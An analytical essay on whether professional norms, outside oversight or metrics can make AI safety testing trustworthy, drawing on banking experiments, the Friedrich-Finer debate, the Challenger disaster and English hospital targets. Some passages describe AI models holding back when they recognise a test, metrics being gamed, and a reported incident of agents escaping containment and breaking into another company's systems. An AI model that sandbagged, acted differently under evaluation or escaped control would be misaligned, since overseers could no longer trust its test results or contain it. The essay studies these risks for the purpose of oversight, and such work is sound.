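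Evetts's distinction helps in judging the second version of the release decision, in which the model goes out only if the testing team signs a statement that it is safe. If testers across the industry agreed on what the signature means and would shun a colleague who signed dishonestly, the signature is some evidence that the model is safe. If the company drafted the statement, decides who sits on the team and can replace anyone who refuses, the signature may show only that staff did as they were told. The two kinds of professionalism are often mixed in practice, and an occupation that sets its own standards can set them to suit itself. But an outsider can still ask whether the standard could ever require someone to defy her employer.

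### A code of ethics that made no difference

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, adopted a code of ethics for its field in 1972. The ACM intends the code to be a basis for ethical decisions, and in 2018 updated it for the first time since 1992. McNamara and colleagues tested whether the code affected what software developers said they would do. They asked 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience to imagine that they had just joined a company as its lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

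Each participant then considered 11 dilemmas, many adapted from questions that programmers had posted online. In one, a developer could either download the company's data to a personal hard drive to work at home or stay late at the office. Participants chose between two courses of action or said they were unsure. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any dilemma, among either students or professionals. In a dilemma resembling the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would write the software to cheat the test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

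The experiment could have missed a modest effect. In a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose one of the two answers, compared with 59% of those who had not, a difference that could be chance in samples this small. The comparison group had also just read that their employer cared about ethics, which may have influenced their answers. People's answers to a questionnaire may also differ from what they would do at work. McNamara and colleagues noted that several earlier studies in other fields had found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code in front of them, though some had found no effect.

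Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a published code as evidence of a norm. Only 51 of the 105 professionals had heard of the ACM before the study, and only 39 knew that it had a code. Programmers do not need to join the ACM or follow its code to get a job, so for most of these people the code came from a society they did not belong to, and it was presented as the policy of a fictional company. Of the 105, 100 said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation, but this general approval of ethics gave them no specific guidance on the emissions software.

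The nineteen students who mentioned recognising the Volkswagen scandal did stand out, because none of them said they would write the cheating software. The researchers did not choose which students knew about the scandal, so these students may simply have paid more attention to such things. A notorious case may also be better than a list of principles at teaching people what their occupation condemns.

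### Bankers who cheat when they think about work

A strong norm can still be a bad one. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested 128 employees of a large international bank, with an average of 11.5 years' experience in the industry. Some, chosen at random, answered seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them and what they did there, while the rest answered questions about other things, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew before each toss whether heads or tails would win about $20, so they could claim up to $200 with no risk of exposure. To imitate competition at work, the researchers paid only those who reported winning at least as much as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial.

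No one could tell whether an individual banker had lied, but honest reports from the whole group should average about 50% wins. The bankers who had answered questions about everyday topics such as television reported 51.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Those who had been thinking about their jobs reported 58.2%, which implies that they passed off about 16% of their losing tosses as wins. Reminding 133 people in other industries of their jobs had no significant effect on their reports. Questions about banking didn't affect the reports of 222 students either, which makes it less likely that thinking about money alone caused the cheating.

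The results suggested that these bankers were as honest as anyone else until they thought of themselves as bankers. Professional identity seemed to have influenced them much as Akerlof and Kranton would predict, but toward the wrong ideal. Bankers reminded of their jobs agreed more strongly that social status depends mainly on financial success, and those who agreed more strongly tended to report more wins. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, suggested instead that features of the experiment had led the reminded bankers to act as their job requires. Even then, customers would have reason to worry about a job that requires people to misreport results.

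The result has not held up well elsewhere. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, ran a very similar experiment with 620 employees of a commercial bank in the Asia Pacific region and 148 employees of another in the Middle East. Employees thinking about work reported wins on 54% of tosses rather than 53% in the first bank, and 57% rather than about 55% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both were much smaller than the 6.6 points in the original study. In the Asia Pacific bank, both groups reported more wins than honest reporting would likely produce, so employees there apparently cheated a little whether or not they were thinking about work.

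Rahwan and colleagues took this as a sign that the culture of banking varies from place to place. They may be right, but their study cannot rule out other explanations. They approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Many of the institutions were worried about what the study might find. *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (Ritter, 2019) reports Cohn and colleagues' reply that banks with a history of misconduct had probably stayed away. The bank in Cohn and colleagues' own study had been in several high-profile legal disputes over its business practices. Their result might also have been partly due to chance, since the sample was only 128 people.

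Cohn and colleagues said in a note published by the University of Zurich (2014) that only a random sample of the whole banking industry could support a conclusion about its culture, and they had not claimed that bankers in general are dishonest. The same caution applies to relying on an occupation's good character. A visitor who found that one AI laboratory's testers were scrupulous would learn little about the testers at another, and a laboratory that expected an embarrassing answer could decline the visit.

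Banking also lacks most of what Freidson thought made a profession. The questions in these experiments reminded people of their employer and their position there, and most of these people needed no licence and had no professional body that could expel them. The experiments therefore show what can happen when people identify with an occupation that has no strong tradition of duty to outsiders, and they are poor evidence about doctors or engineers.

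### The Dutch banker's oath

Cohn and colleagues thought that an oath like the one doctors take might give bankers better norms. The Netherlands was already trying this, and since January 2015 Dutch law has required everyone who works in the financial sector to swear or promise to work ethically and with care, at a ceremony arranged by their employer. They must weigh the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society, and in doing so "make the customer's interests central". Employees are personally responsible for keeping the oath, and an independent foundation can hold them to account for breaking it.

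It is hard to say which of Evetts's two kinds of professionalism the Dutch bankers' oath represents. The Dutch banking association (NVB) presented the oath in *Oath and discipline* as the industry's own initiative, but the initiative came from the banks, not their employees. Personal duties and a disciplinary body outside the employer are features of an established profession, although here the authorities and employers created them first and hoped that the norms would follow.

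Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent 51 trained people posing as customers to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each customer said they wanted to buy a car for €8,000 and were thinking of borrowing the money, but had €12,000 in savings. The independent Dutch institute for household budgeting recommended that someone in this position keep about €3,800 in reserve, so the customer could pay for the car from savings and a loan would mostly benefit the bank. Advisers could not legally earn commission on the loan, but lending could help them meet performance targets and get promoted. After each visit, the customer recorded how strongly the adviser had recommended borrowing and how strongly the adviser had recommended using savings.

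In a third of the visits the customer only asked for advice, and in 46.3% of these the adviser recommended the loan more strongly than the savings. In another third, the customer first mentioned having heard of the banker's oath and asked what it was for, and 29.9% of advisers favoured the loan. In the remaining visits, the customer complained that their own bank seemed to care more about profits than about clients, and asked how this bank protected clients' interests. In these visits 35.8% of advisers favoured the loan, which was not significantly lower than the share with no prompt.

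The study measured the effect of a reminder of the oath. It could not measure the effect of the oath itself, because every adviser had to take it. Still, the oath was far from sufficient, since almost half of the advisers who heard no reminder favoured the loan. Mentioning the oath changed what some advisers did, and the researchers suggested that it brought to mind a whole set of norms and values. Advisers may instead have acted out of self-interest, thinking that a customer who asks about the oath also knows where to complain. Both explanations fit the weaker result for the general question about clients' interests, because that question did not mention the oath or imply a penalty for breaking it.

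Weitzel and Kirchler asked 122 officials and other experts who worked on Dutch financial policy to predict the results before they were known. The experts overestimated how much mentioning the oath would help, and wrongly expected that the general question about clients' interests would help too. A regulator who hopes to rely on professional norms could easily make the same mistake.

### When a norm is a reason to trust

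A norm that outsiders can use must be specific enough for a colleague to recognise when someone has broken it. The Dutch oath is so loose that an adviser who pushes a loan can tell himself he is balancing the customer's interests with those of the shareholders. Testers who promised only to be responsible could similarly tell themselves they were balancing safety against a rival's release date. That would be harder if the norm was that nobody signs a safety statement after seeing signs that the model held back during the test, and that anyone who learns of such a signature reports it. This norm also puts the people at risk ahead of the employer and covers what to do after the employer has said no, the point at which the Volkswagen engineers stopped.

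Anyone who could replace a person who refuses to sign must also hold the norm. If the two doubters in the release decision will not sign, their manager can ask two other people, and one willing signatory may be enough. In Gujarat, auditors known for leniency could expect more business, and a company under pressure would have the same reason to prefer lenient testers. The norm therefore has to be common enough across the occupation that a company has trouble finding someone less strict. The managers who choose the tests and set the deadlines, many of whom used to be testers, must hold it too.

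Someone must remind professionals of a norm when they are making a decision it applies to. In the Dutch banks, the customer did this by asking a question across the desk, but the people a dangerous model might harm are not in the meeting where the company decides whether to release it. Only colleagues can remind one another there, and they may find it more comfortable to say nothing, as Freidson's doctors did.

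Finally, outsiders need evidence that members of an occupation follow their professional norms and enforce them. A written code is weak evidence, because any company can easily publish one. Better evidence would be cases in which people gave something up to keep a norm, by refusing to sign off, delaying a release or leaving a well-paid job, and other members of the occupation backed them. Cases in which members broke a norm and could not find similar work afterwards would also help. Without either kind of evidence, the public has no good reason to rely on the occupation's standards, even if they are high.

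## Inner standards or outside control: Friedrich, Finer and the Challenger disaster

Long before AI companies existed, governments had to rely on experts whom few others could judge. In the 1930s and 1940s, two political scientists, Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer, argued about whether the public could depend on officials' own standards or had to control officials from outside. Jackson (2009), in *Responsibility versus accountability in the Friedrich‐Finer debate*, credits the exchange with shaping the theory and practice of government in much of the Western world. Friedrich would have preferred the version of the release decision in which the testers must sign a statement, and Finer the version in which an auditor checks a score against a limit.

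### Friedrich's case for inner responsibility

Friedrich, who taught at Harvard, set out his position in a 1940 essay, "Public Policy and the Nature of Administrative Responsibility". He began from the premise that officials help make policy as well as carry it out. A legislature may vote for an income tax, but officials settle hundreds of questions about how to collect it, and their answers affect who pays.

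He also thought that outsiders could not direct this work. Elections and parliamentary questions were too blunt to guide a large technical service, and a minister could not give orders about a problem that only the specialists had noticed. He thought the public wanted officials to do the job well but had no wishes about technical matters for them to follow. In a passage quoted by Turner (2023), in *Carl Friedrich’s Path to “Totalitarianism”*, Friedrich denied that there was any "will of the people" about the technicalities of collecting revenue.

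If this is right, responsible conduct has to come mainly from the officials themselves, guided by professional standards and by fellow experts who can tell good work from bad. Friedrich believed officials would still take the public into account, because people in power adjust their conduct in advance to the reactions they expect. A foreign ministry, for example, avoids a policy that would cause an outcry even though nobody has forbidden it. He also wanted officials to answer for failing to act as much as for acting wrongly. That is hard to achieve by punishing mistakes, because doing nothing is often safest for someone who fears blame.

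Much of this applies to testing AI models. No legislator can say how to test for an ability that no earlier model had, and the public has no opinion on how many volunteers such a test needs.

### Finer's case for outside control

Finer replied in *Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government* (1941). He accepted most of Friedrich's facts but disagreed about what followed from them. To Finer, responsibility meant an arrangement for correcting and punishing officials, up to dismissal, and he thought elected representatives had to be in charge of it. These representatives, he wrote, should determine what officials do "to the most minute degree that is technically feasible" (quoted in Turner).

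Part of Finer's argument was that officials in a democracy are supposed to do what the public wants. An official who substitutes his own view of what it needs makes a decision that belongs to someone else, however expert he is. In the release decision, the testers are the best people to judge whether the model raised the volunteers' marks by 17 points or by more than 20. But a biologist has no special authority to decide how much danger strangers should bear so that a company can sell its model three months earlier.

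The other part of Finer's argument was about human nature. He thought that even well-meaning people's sense of duty goes wrong when nobody outside can correct it. When the evidence is unclear, an official who answers only to himself will tend to judge in his own favor. Finer expected some officials to neglect their duties, some to abuse their power, and others to do more than they were asked out of zeal. He accepted that professional standards could help, but only in addition to legal and political control.

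### What each could answer

Friedrich's best answer to Finer is that control requires knowledge. Even Finer asked for only as much direction as was "technically feasible", and often only the officials know how much that is. The controllers also need supervision. Turner and Mazur (2025), in *Response*, describe government as a chain of people acting for other people, in which those higher up keep inventing ways to supervise and those lower down keep finding ways round them. Courts, inspectors and oversight boards are part of the same chain, and their members have their own aims and discretion, so at some point someone has to behave well without supervision.

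Turner and Mazur, however, regard Friedrich's theory as an ideology that reassures the public and gives officials a convenient vocabulary for justifying what they do. Friedrich had also predicted that Germany would remain a constitutional democracy with its professional civil service as the backbone, but the officials whose rationality and morals he had praised did not stop Hitler. As Turner recounts, Friedrich admitted in a 1937 textbook that "the doings of the National Socialists make me look like a fool".

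This answer supports Finer strongly but not decisively. One failed forecast does not refute a theory, and Finer's own rule would not have done better in Germany, because an official who has learned to obey whoever lawfully governs has no more reason to resist than one who follows his profession's standards. Finer could reply that he meant the rule only for democracies, but then officials must judge for themselves when a democracy has ended, since their superiors will not tell them. The German case does count against the belief that skilled people who take pride in their work will also refuse to do it for a bad purpose.

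Finer's point about who may decide is harder for Friedrich to answer. Even if Friedrich is right that people only want the job done well, they still have to know whether it was, and Turner objects that Friedrich never made clear how they could. A taxpayer at least receives a bill, but people receive no such sign when a safety team protects them from an epidemic or, for a while, when it fails to.

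### The Challenger launch

The loss of the American space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is a better test than Germany because the experts were working on a technical problem and wanted the mission to succeed. The company Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two rocket boosters in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol engineers warned NASA officials by teleconference that the seals might fail in the freezing weather forecast for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's managers at first backed the engineers, but changed the company's recommendation after NASA objected. According to testimony to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, one executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all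 seven astronauts.

Told this way, the story favours Friedrich, since the professionals were right and the people above them would not listen. Romzek and Dubnick (1987), in *Accountability in the Public Sector*, developed an argument of this kind. They thought that the commission had concentrated too much on technical and managerial faults and too little on the demands that NASA was trying to satisfy. They distinguished four types of accountability, according to whether control comes from inside or outside an organisation and how tight it is:

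- Under bureaucratic accountability, staff answer to their superiors for following orders and procedures. The control is internal and tight.
- Under legal accountability, an outside body such as a court or legislature can enforce a law or contract. The control is external and tight.
- Under professional accountability, managers defer to experts, who answer to the standards of their field. The control is internal and loose.
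- Under political accountability, the organisation responds to those whose support it needs, such as elected politicians and the public. The control is external and loose.

An organisation usually faces several of these kinds of accountability at once. An AI developer is legally accountable to California for following its safety framework, while its testers may be bureaucratically accountable to a manager for meeting a deadline and professionally accountable to other testers for the quality of their work.

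According to Romzek and Dubnick, NASA's strength in the 1960s was its reliance on professional accountability. Later it put more effort into satisfying politicians and its own hierarchy, which distracted it from its professional standards and safeguards. They did not think these demands were improper. An agency that spends public money should expect questions about its schedule and costs. But meeting those demands weakened the arrangements on which safety depended. They also warned that the reforms under way after the accident continued the move away from professional accountability and were as likely to worsen NASA's difficulties as to improve its performance.

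If they were right, more accountability can make an organisation less safe, which is a risk of Finer's remedy that he did not consider. But they assume that NASA's professional standards were sound and that other pressures overrode them.

### How damaged seals became normal

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan gives reasons to doubt this assumption. She accepts that NASA was under pressure. In her account, political and budgetary decisions turned its technical culture into a "culture of production" in which schedules and costs mattered alongside engineering. NASA had to keep launching to secure its yearly funding from Congress. It declared the shuttle operational after only four flights, and later cut its safety staff while flying more often. But the engineers had also been finding damaged seals for years, and had repeatedly judged them safe to fly.

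Vaughan calls the process at NASA the normalisation of deviance. People depart from what they originally expected or required, nothing terrible happens, and they come to treat the departure as normal.

The shuttle was an experimental machine, whatever NASA called it. Engineers kept changing the design, flight conditions were unpredictable, and the shuttle came back from every mission with problems in many of its parts. Problems were therefore normal, and a seal partly eaten away by hot gas was one of many.

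The early warnings were mixed. A flight with damage would be followed by one with less damage or none, which persuaded the engineers that they had fixed the fault and understood its cause. Other warnings were weak. When damage exceeded what they had come to accept, the circumstances seemed so unusual that the engineers did not expect them to recur. Eventually the damage became routine, occurring so often that the engineers took the pattern as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

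Each safe return seemed to confirm this judgement, though it was poor evidence. The shuttle had flown 24 times without disaster before Challenger's last launch. Even if every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, a risk most people would refuse to take, there would still have been about a 38% chance (0.96^24) of 24 safe flights in a row.

NASA's procedures then made the judgement harder to reverse. The system for tracking problems highlighted only those outside the existing range of experience, so damage that the engineers had once accepted no longer stood out. Before each launch, the project's conclusions went through a four-tier Flight Readiness Review that was meant to be adversarial. But the senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for information and analysis, and they ratified the decision to fly with damaged seals instead of challenging it. Vaughan calls this structural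 secrecy. Nobody had hidden the damage, and everyone at the agency knew about it, but the structure of the organisation obscured how serious it was.

The people involved halted flights for faults that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, and they followed the rules with some care, so they were not reckless. Following the rules reassured them that they had done everything possible to make the flight safe. Their standards still worked for obvious dangers but had drifted where the evidence was ambiguous and a thorough investigation would have caused delay.

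In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck it. Foam had been coming off for years, and engineers had accepted this too. A few days after the accident the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a similar piece and discounted it as a probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it". The official investigators compared the two accidents and found few differences in their organisational causes. Their agreement with Vaughan supports her account less than independent agreement would, because she worked on the investigation's staff and they drew on her earlier book. But the long history of accepted foam damage does not depend on her interpretation.

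### What the drift means for the dispute

Romzek and Dubnick's account and Vaughan's can largely be reconciled. Managers did override professional judgement on the evening before the launch, but by then the engineers had little evidence to defend it. The presidential commission found that nobody had analysed the flight history carefully, so the data needed to assess the risk were not available during the argument. Engineers who had previously approved flights with damaged seals had to show overnight why this one was different. The earlier drift in their own standards had made it easier for managers to dismiss them.

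This weakens Friedrich's argument where he was most confident. He relied on fellow experts to notice when an official's judgement was poor, but NASA's experts had worked from the same analysis and approved the same flights, so their agreement added little assurance. Finer's suspicion that officials give themselves the benefit of the doubt fits NASA's handling of the seals rather well. It also explains that handling better than dishonesty does, because the engineers would willingly have sworn that they were following their standards.

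The disaster also counts against Finer's remedy of outside control. NASA had an external safety panel, but it inspected infrequently, and problems reached safety staff only if NASA's engineers had called them serious. The internal safety organisation depended on NASA for money and could not run its own tests. The White House and Congress, the elected officials Finer wanted in charge, had real power over NASA, and their budget decisions helped create the pressure to launch.

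The commission recommended that NASA set up a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each of its centres kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and was funded by the activities it was supposed to oversee. Later political and budgetary decisions undid some of the other changes. The Columbia accident fits Romzek and Dubnick's warning that reform might make things worse, but it fits equally well with the view that NASA never properly tried the most important reform.

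Neither Friedrich nor Finer paid enough attention to where people who judge others' work get their evidence. Someone could have interrupted the drift if they had been able to test the seals themselves and had no earlier approvals to defend. This could have been an outside inspector, like the engineering colleges that repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat, or an engineer from another organisation acting on professional standards. A legislator with the power to punish NASA could not have done it by reading the agency's own summaries.

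### Are AI developers drifting too?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026) that the same process threatens AI companies. They compare Challenger with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2018 and 2019 crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and find four mechanisms that they believe are also present in AI.

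Pressure to produce is the most familiar of these. AI companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, so a test that might delay a release looks like an obstacle, and whoever wants to wait has to justify the delay. Past success also gives false assurance. A company that has released a model without incident tends to conclude that both the model and the tests were good enough, and finds it harder to justify stricter tests for the next one. Structural secrecy arises because safety teams, product teams and executives work separately, so a worrying finding may be recorded without affecting the decision. Some researchers have publicly complained of this on leaving.

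The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator was nominally responsible for, and the regulator's managers overruled objections from their own engineers. Barkett and colleagues liken this to AI companies that write, run and enforce their own safety tests. The comparison is fair for much of the testing but understates recent changes in the law. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and the EU's code calls for outside evaluators.

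The process might affect the two testers in the release decision as follows. The first time a model's output includes a remark that the task looks like a test, they are alarmed and the team investigates. It finds no effect on the score, and the company releases the model without any visible harm. The next model makes such remarks more often, and the team notes that this is within the range seen before. Two models later, a new tester who raises the matter learns that all models do this. Everyone on the team might still sincerely hold the norm that nobody signs a release after seeing evidence that a model held back, but they would no longer count the remarks as evidence.

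Barkett and colleagues call their contribution "conceptual rather than empirical", and concede that the conditions they point to are consistent with normalisation but do not prove that it is happening. The departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety frameworks could also occur in organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. A full record of drift usually exists only after a disaster, when investigators can make people hand over documents.

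Barkett and colleagues also chose three thoroughly investigated failures, which can illustrate how drift works but not how often it ends in catastrophe. They cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in every industry examined, including healthcare, rail and oil and gas. The review makes it more plausible that AI companies have these dynamics too. But if nearly every hazardous industry has them, their presence does little to predict which organisation will have an accident.

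It is also unclear what standard an AI company would be drifting from. NASA's engineers could inspect a seal, measure the damage and compare it with what they had originally expected. AI developers have no mature standard like this, and it is often unclear whether a model's behaviour is a worrying anomaly or ordinary. Barkett and colleagues think this makes the danger greater, since people cannot correct what they cannot see, but it also makes the claim harder to test. They mention the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their containment and broke into another company's systems. That was evidence of dangerous behaviour by models, but showing normalisation would also require evidence that staff had seen milder versions of it earlier and grown used to them.

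AI companies do seem to have one advantage, since they employ many people who study and write about these risks. Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough while the pressures remain, and NASA's history supports them. After Challenger, the agency publicly promised to treat the shuttle as experimental and to put safety ahead of the schedule, but it kept flying despite foam damage until it lost Columbia.

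Barkett and colleagues also propose learning more before an accident by collecting successive versions of companies' safety frameworks, recording whether each change made them stricter or looser, and comparing the dates with outside events. Changes that follow new safety information would suggest that companies are learning, while looser wording that follows competitors' moves would suggest that their standards are drifting. Some known revisions look permissive, such as Google DeepMind's vaguer wording on the acceleration of AI research, but a few striking examples cannot establish a trend. The dates may also fail to distinguish learning from drift, because a rival's new model is often both a competitive threat and new information about what such models can do.

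## Can a safety regime rest on metrics alone?

An inspector who tested the shuttle's seals could have given NASA numbers that were hard to explain away. A regulator with enough numbers of this kind might seem to have no need to care how AI developers' staff think about their work. The case against relying on metrics alone, meaning numbers or pass marks that stand for a quality such as safety, has four premises:

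1. No set of metrics covers everything that makes a developer safe.
2. When rewards or penalties depend on metrics, effort moves towards what the metrics cover.
3. Whoever is under measurement learns how the measure works, and can raise the score without improving safety.
4. The worst failures are so rare that even honest results reveal little about them.

If these premises are true, a dangerous developer could pass every test, and a regulator who saw only the scores could not tell it from a safe one. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

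### Premise 1: metrics leave things out

In *What's measured is what matters*, a study of English health care, Bevan and Hood (2006) pointed out that governing by targets assumes a part can stand for the whole. They divided what a government cares about into what it can measure well, what it can measure only imperfectly, and what it has no usable data on. Most indicators are imperfect. They raise false alarms and miss real problems, so a bad reading is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of failure.

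How often an AI model refuses harmful requests is easy to measure. But in November 2026 Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might respond well at first, then give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context. Developers can add tests with longer conversations, but it is harder to measure how much effort testers put into making the model fail, or whether a manager would listen to a worried tester.

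When a developer meets all its targets, a regulator cannot tell from the scores alone how it did so. Bevan and Hood listed four possible explanations. Everything may be fine. The organisation may have met the targets by neglecting whatever the targets left out. It may have satisfied their wording while defeating their purpose. Or its staff may have manipulated the data.

A defender of metrics can reply that anything that matters to safety must make some observable difference, so anyone who can describe it can turn it into an indicator. In the release decision, the company could count how often the model's answers become less detailed after a remark about testing, and set a limit on how often this may happen. An anonymous survey could ask whether staff feel able to report bad news.

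This reply is right that the unmeasured part of safety can shrink. But the testers had to notice the pattern before anyone could count it, and they noticed it without the help of any indicator. The next model may behave in a way nobody has seen before, and the company may have to decide whether to release it before anyone can reliably measure that behavior. The premise is therefore true of any particular release, even if every part of safety can eventually be measured.

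### Premise 2: effort moves towards the metric

Gaps in the metrics matter more because people often put less effort into work that isn't measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave an economic explanation for this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. A bonus for one part of a job can make people work harder, but it also affects how they divide their attention among all the parts.

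In the simplest version of the model, every task takes the worker the same effort per hour. She will do two tasks only if the last hour on each brings her the same reward. If the employer cannot measure one of them, an hour spent on it earns nothing extra, so any bonus for the other task leads her to spend all her time on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom applied this to a builder who can finish a house on time, which the owner can measure, and be courteous and attentive to detail, which the owner cannot. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality.

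That result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus because they don't mind doing it. Within that amount, they are willing to divide their time as the employer asks. Economists often leave this assumption out, and Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that it makes little difference in a model with one task but a great deal in a model with several. Professional norms are one possible reason people do unrewarded work.

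A small example shows how a norm and a bonus can pull against each other. A safety researcher has 40 hours a week. She spends m hours on measured work, such as running the tests that a regulator requires, and u hours on unmeasured work, such as reading transcripts for anything strange. She chooses the division that maximises

b·m + n(√m + √u)

Here b is the bonus for each hour of measured work, and n is the strength of the norm that she should do both kinds of work properly. Because of the square roots, the first few hours on a task do more to satisfy the norm than later hours.

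With no bonus, she spends 20 hours on each, whether the norm is strong or weak. With a bonus, she moves time into measured work until the last hour of each kind is worth the same to her:

b + n/(2√m) = n/(2√u)

This can be rearranged as 1/√u − 1/√m = 2b/n. If b is 0.1, unmeasured work falls from 20 hours to about 7 when n is 1, to about 14 when n is 3, and to about 18 when n is 10. If n is 0, she spends all 40 hours on measured work. Because only the ratio of b to n matters, a regulator who doubled the bonus would need a norm twice as strong to keep the same division of time.

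The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured n for a safety researcher. The researcher has done nothing dishonest, because she really runs the extra tests. The example also assumes that the bonus leaves the norm as strong as before. If the bonus weakened the norm, an effect called crowding out, she would spend even less time on the transcripts.

Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their theory fitted some business practices. Electronics firms, for example, tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent representatives, when they had trouble measuring what each person sold. In the theory, employees get weaker incentives than independent contractors do, so they have less reason to neglect work that nobody measures. This hiring pattern fits the theory, but it is not a direct test of what happens to unmeasured work when a firm introduces a bonus.

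Their own article also contains the best answer to the premise. If some tasks in a job are easy to measure and others are hard, the employer can give the measurable ones to one person under strong incentives and the rest to another person for a fixed wage. An AI developer could have one team run the required tests and another look for problems without any targets to meet, so that no individual had to choose between the two.

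But someone at the company must still decide how many people to put on each team. If passing the required tests allows the company to release its model, the managers who set the budget face the same choice as the researcher with her 40 hours. A regulator could require a minimum amount of unscripted testing, much as the EU's Code recommends giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days. That would protect the time for testing but wouldn't ensure that people use it carefully.

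Unlike a bonus, a pass mark gives a company no reward for scoring higher once it has passed, so the company has no further reason to take time from unmeasured work. But a company well above the mark also has no reason to stay there. Bevan and Hood described this as a threshold effect, in which a target improves the worst performers but lets the best ones slip back towards it.

### Premise 3: the measured party learns the measure

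People can also game a metric by raising the score without doing more of the work it is supposed to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed what became Goodhart's law while writing about British governments that tried to control inflation by targeting the money supply. The law, as quoted by Bevan and Hood, holds that a reliable pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it". A high score may be good evidence of quality until people know that someone will reward or punish them for it. They then change their behaviour, and the score becomes weaker evidence of quality.

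The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law in the 1970s. It holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law is mainly about the indicator becoming less informative, and Campbell's law adds that the work itself may get worse.

Evidence for both comes from English hospitals and ambulance services. From 2001 the Department of Health published a yearly star rating for each public health care organisation, based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted most. Managers of poorly rated organisations risked public shaming and dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such published ratings or direct penalties, so Bevan and Hood could compare England with them.

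Reported performance in England improved. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some ambulance services managed only 40%, but after the target began to count heavily in the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. By March 2003, according to official figures, hardly anyone in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of patients on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

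Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of responses fell gradually as response times got longer, but some services' records had a suspicious spike at eight minutes. Services also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening, putting fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category in some areas and more than 50% in others. For 2004–05, officials reported that 96% of emergency patients had waited less than four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said that they had. Patients may misremember their waits, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

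Hospitals could also meet a target without falsifying their figures and still harm patients. Some kept people waiting in ambulances outside until the emergency department was sure of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. A separate study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care, which the ratings did not measure.

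Bevan and Hood could not say how common gaming was, because nobody had systematically audited the data. In the studies they cited, between 7% and 33% of organisations had engaged in it. They suspected that the government preferred not to look, since evidence of gaming would have cast doubt on its success. An AI regulator that was eager to report progress might also avoid looking for gaming.

They also argued that a target regime relies on the motives of the people it measures. Some organisations volunteer their failures. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and chose to suspend the work. Others do not publicise their failures but do not manipulate the data either. A target regime can cope if most organisations are of these two kinds and do not start cheating after seeing others succeed at it. A regulator who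 hoped that metrics would make professional honesty unnecessary would therefore still depend on a good deal of it.

This does not prove that England would have been better off without targets. Even allowing for false reports, it is hard to believe that hospitals invented the whole difference from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. An account of Bevan's research published by LSE, where he taught, quotes Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that the approach worked in England and that waiting times fell sharply. Bevan and Hood wanted to repair the system, not abolish it. A shorter queue helps patients even if the official figures exaggerate the improvement, but a safety score that hides one serious danger may be worse than no score, because it could lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

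### Models that recognise tests

Hospital data are fairly passive, but an AI model can change its behaviour in response to a test. The score can then be misleading even if all the staff are honest. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test, and they usually detect it in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this awareness can bias a result in either direction. A model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

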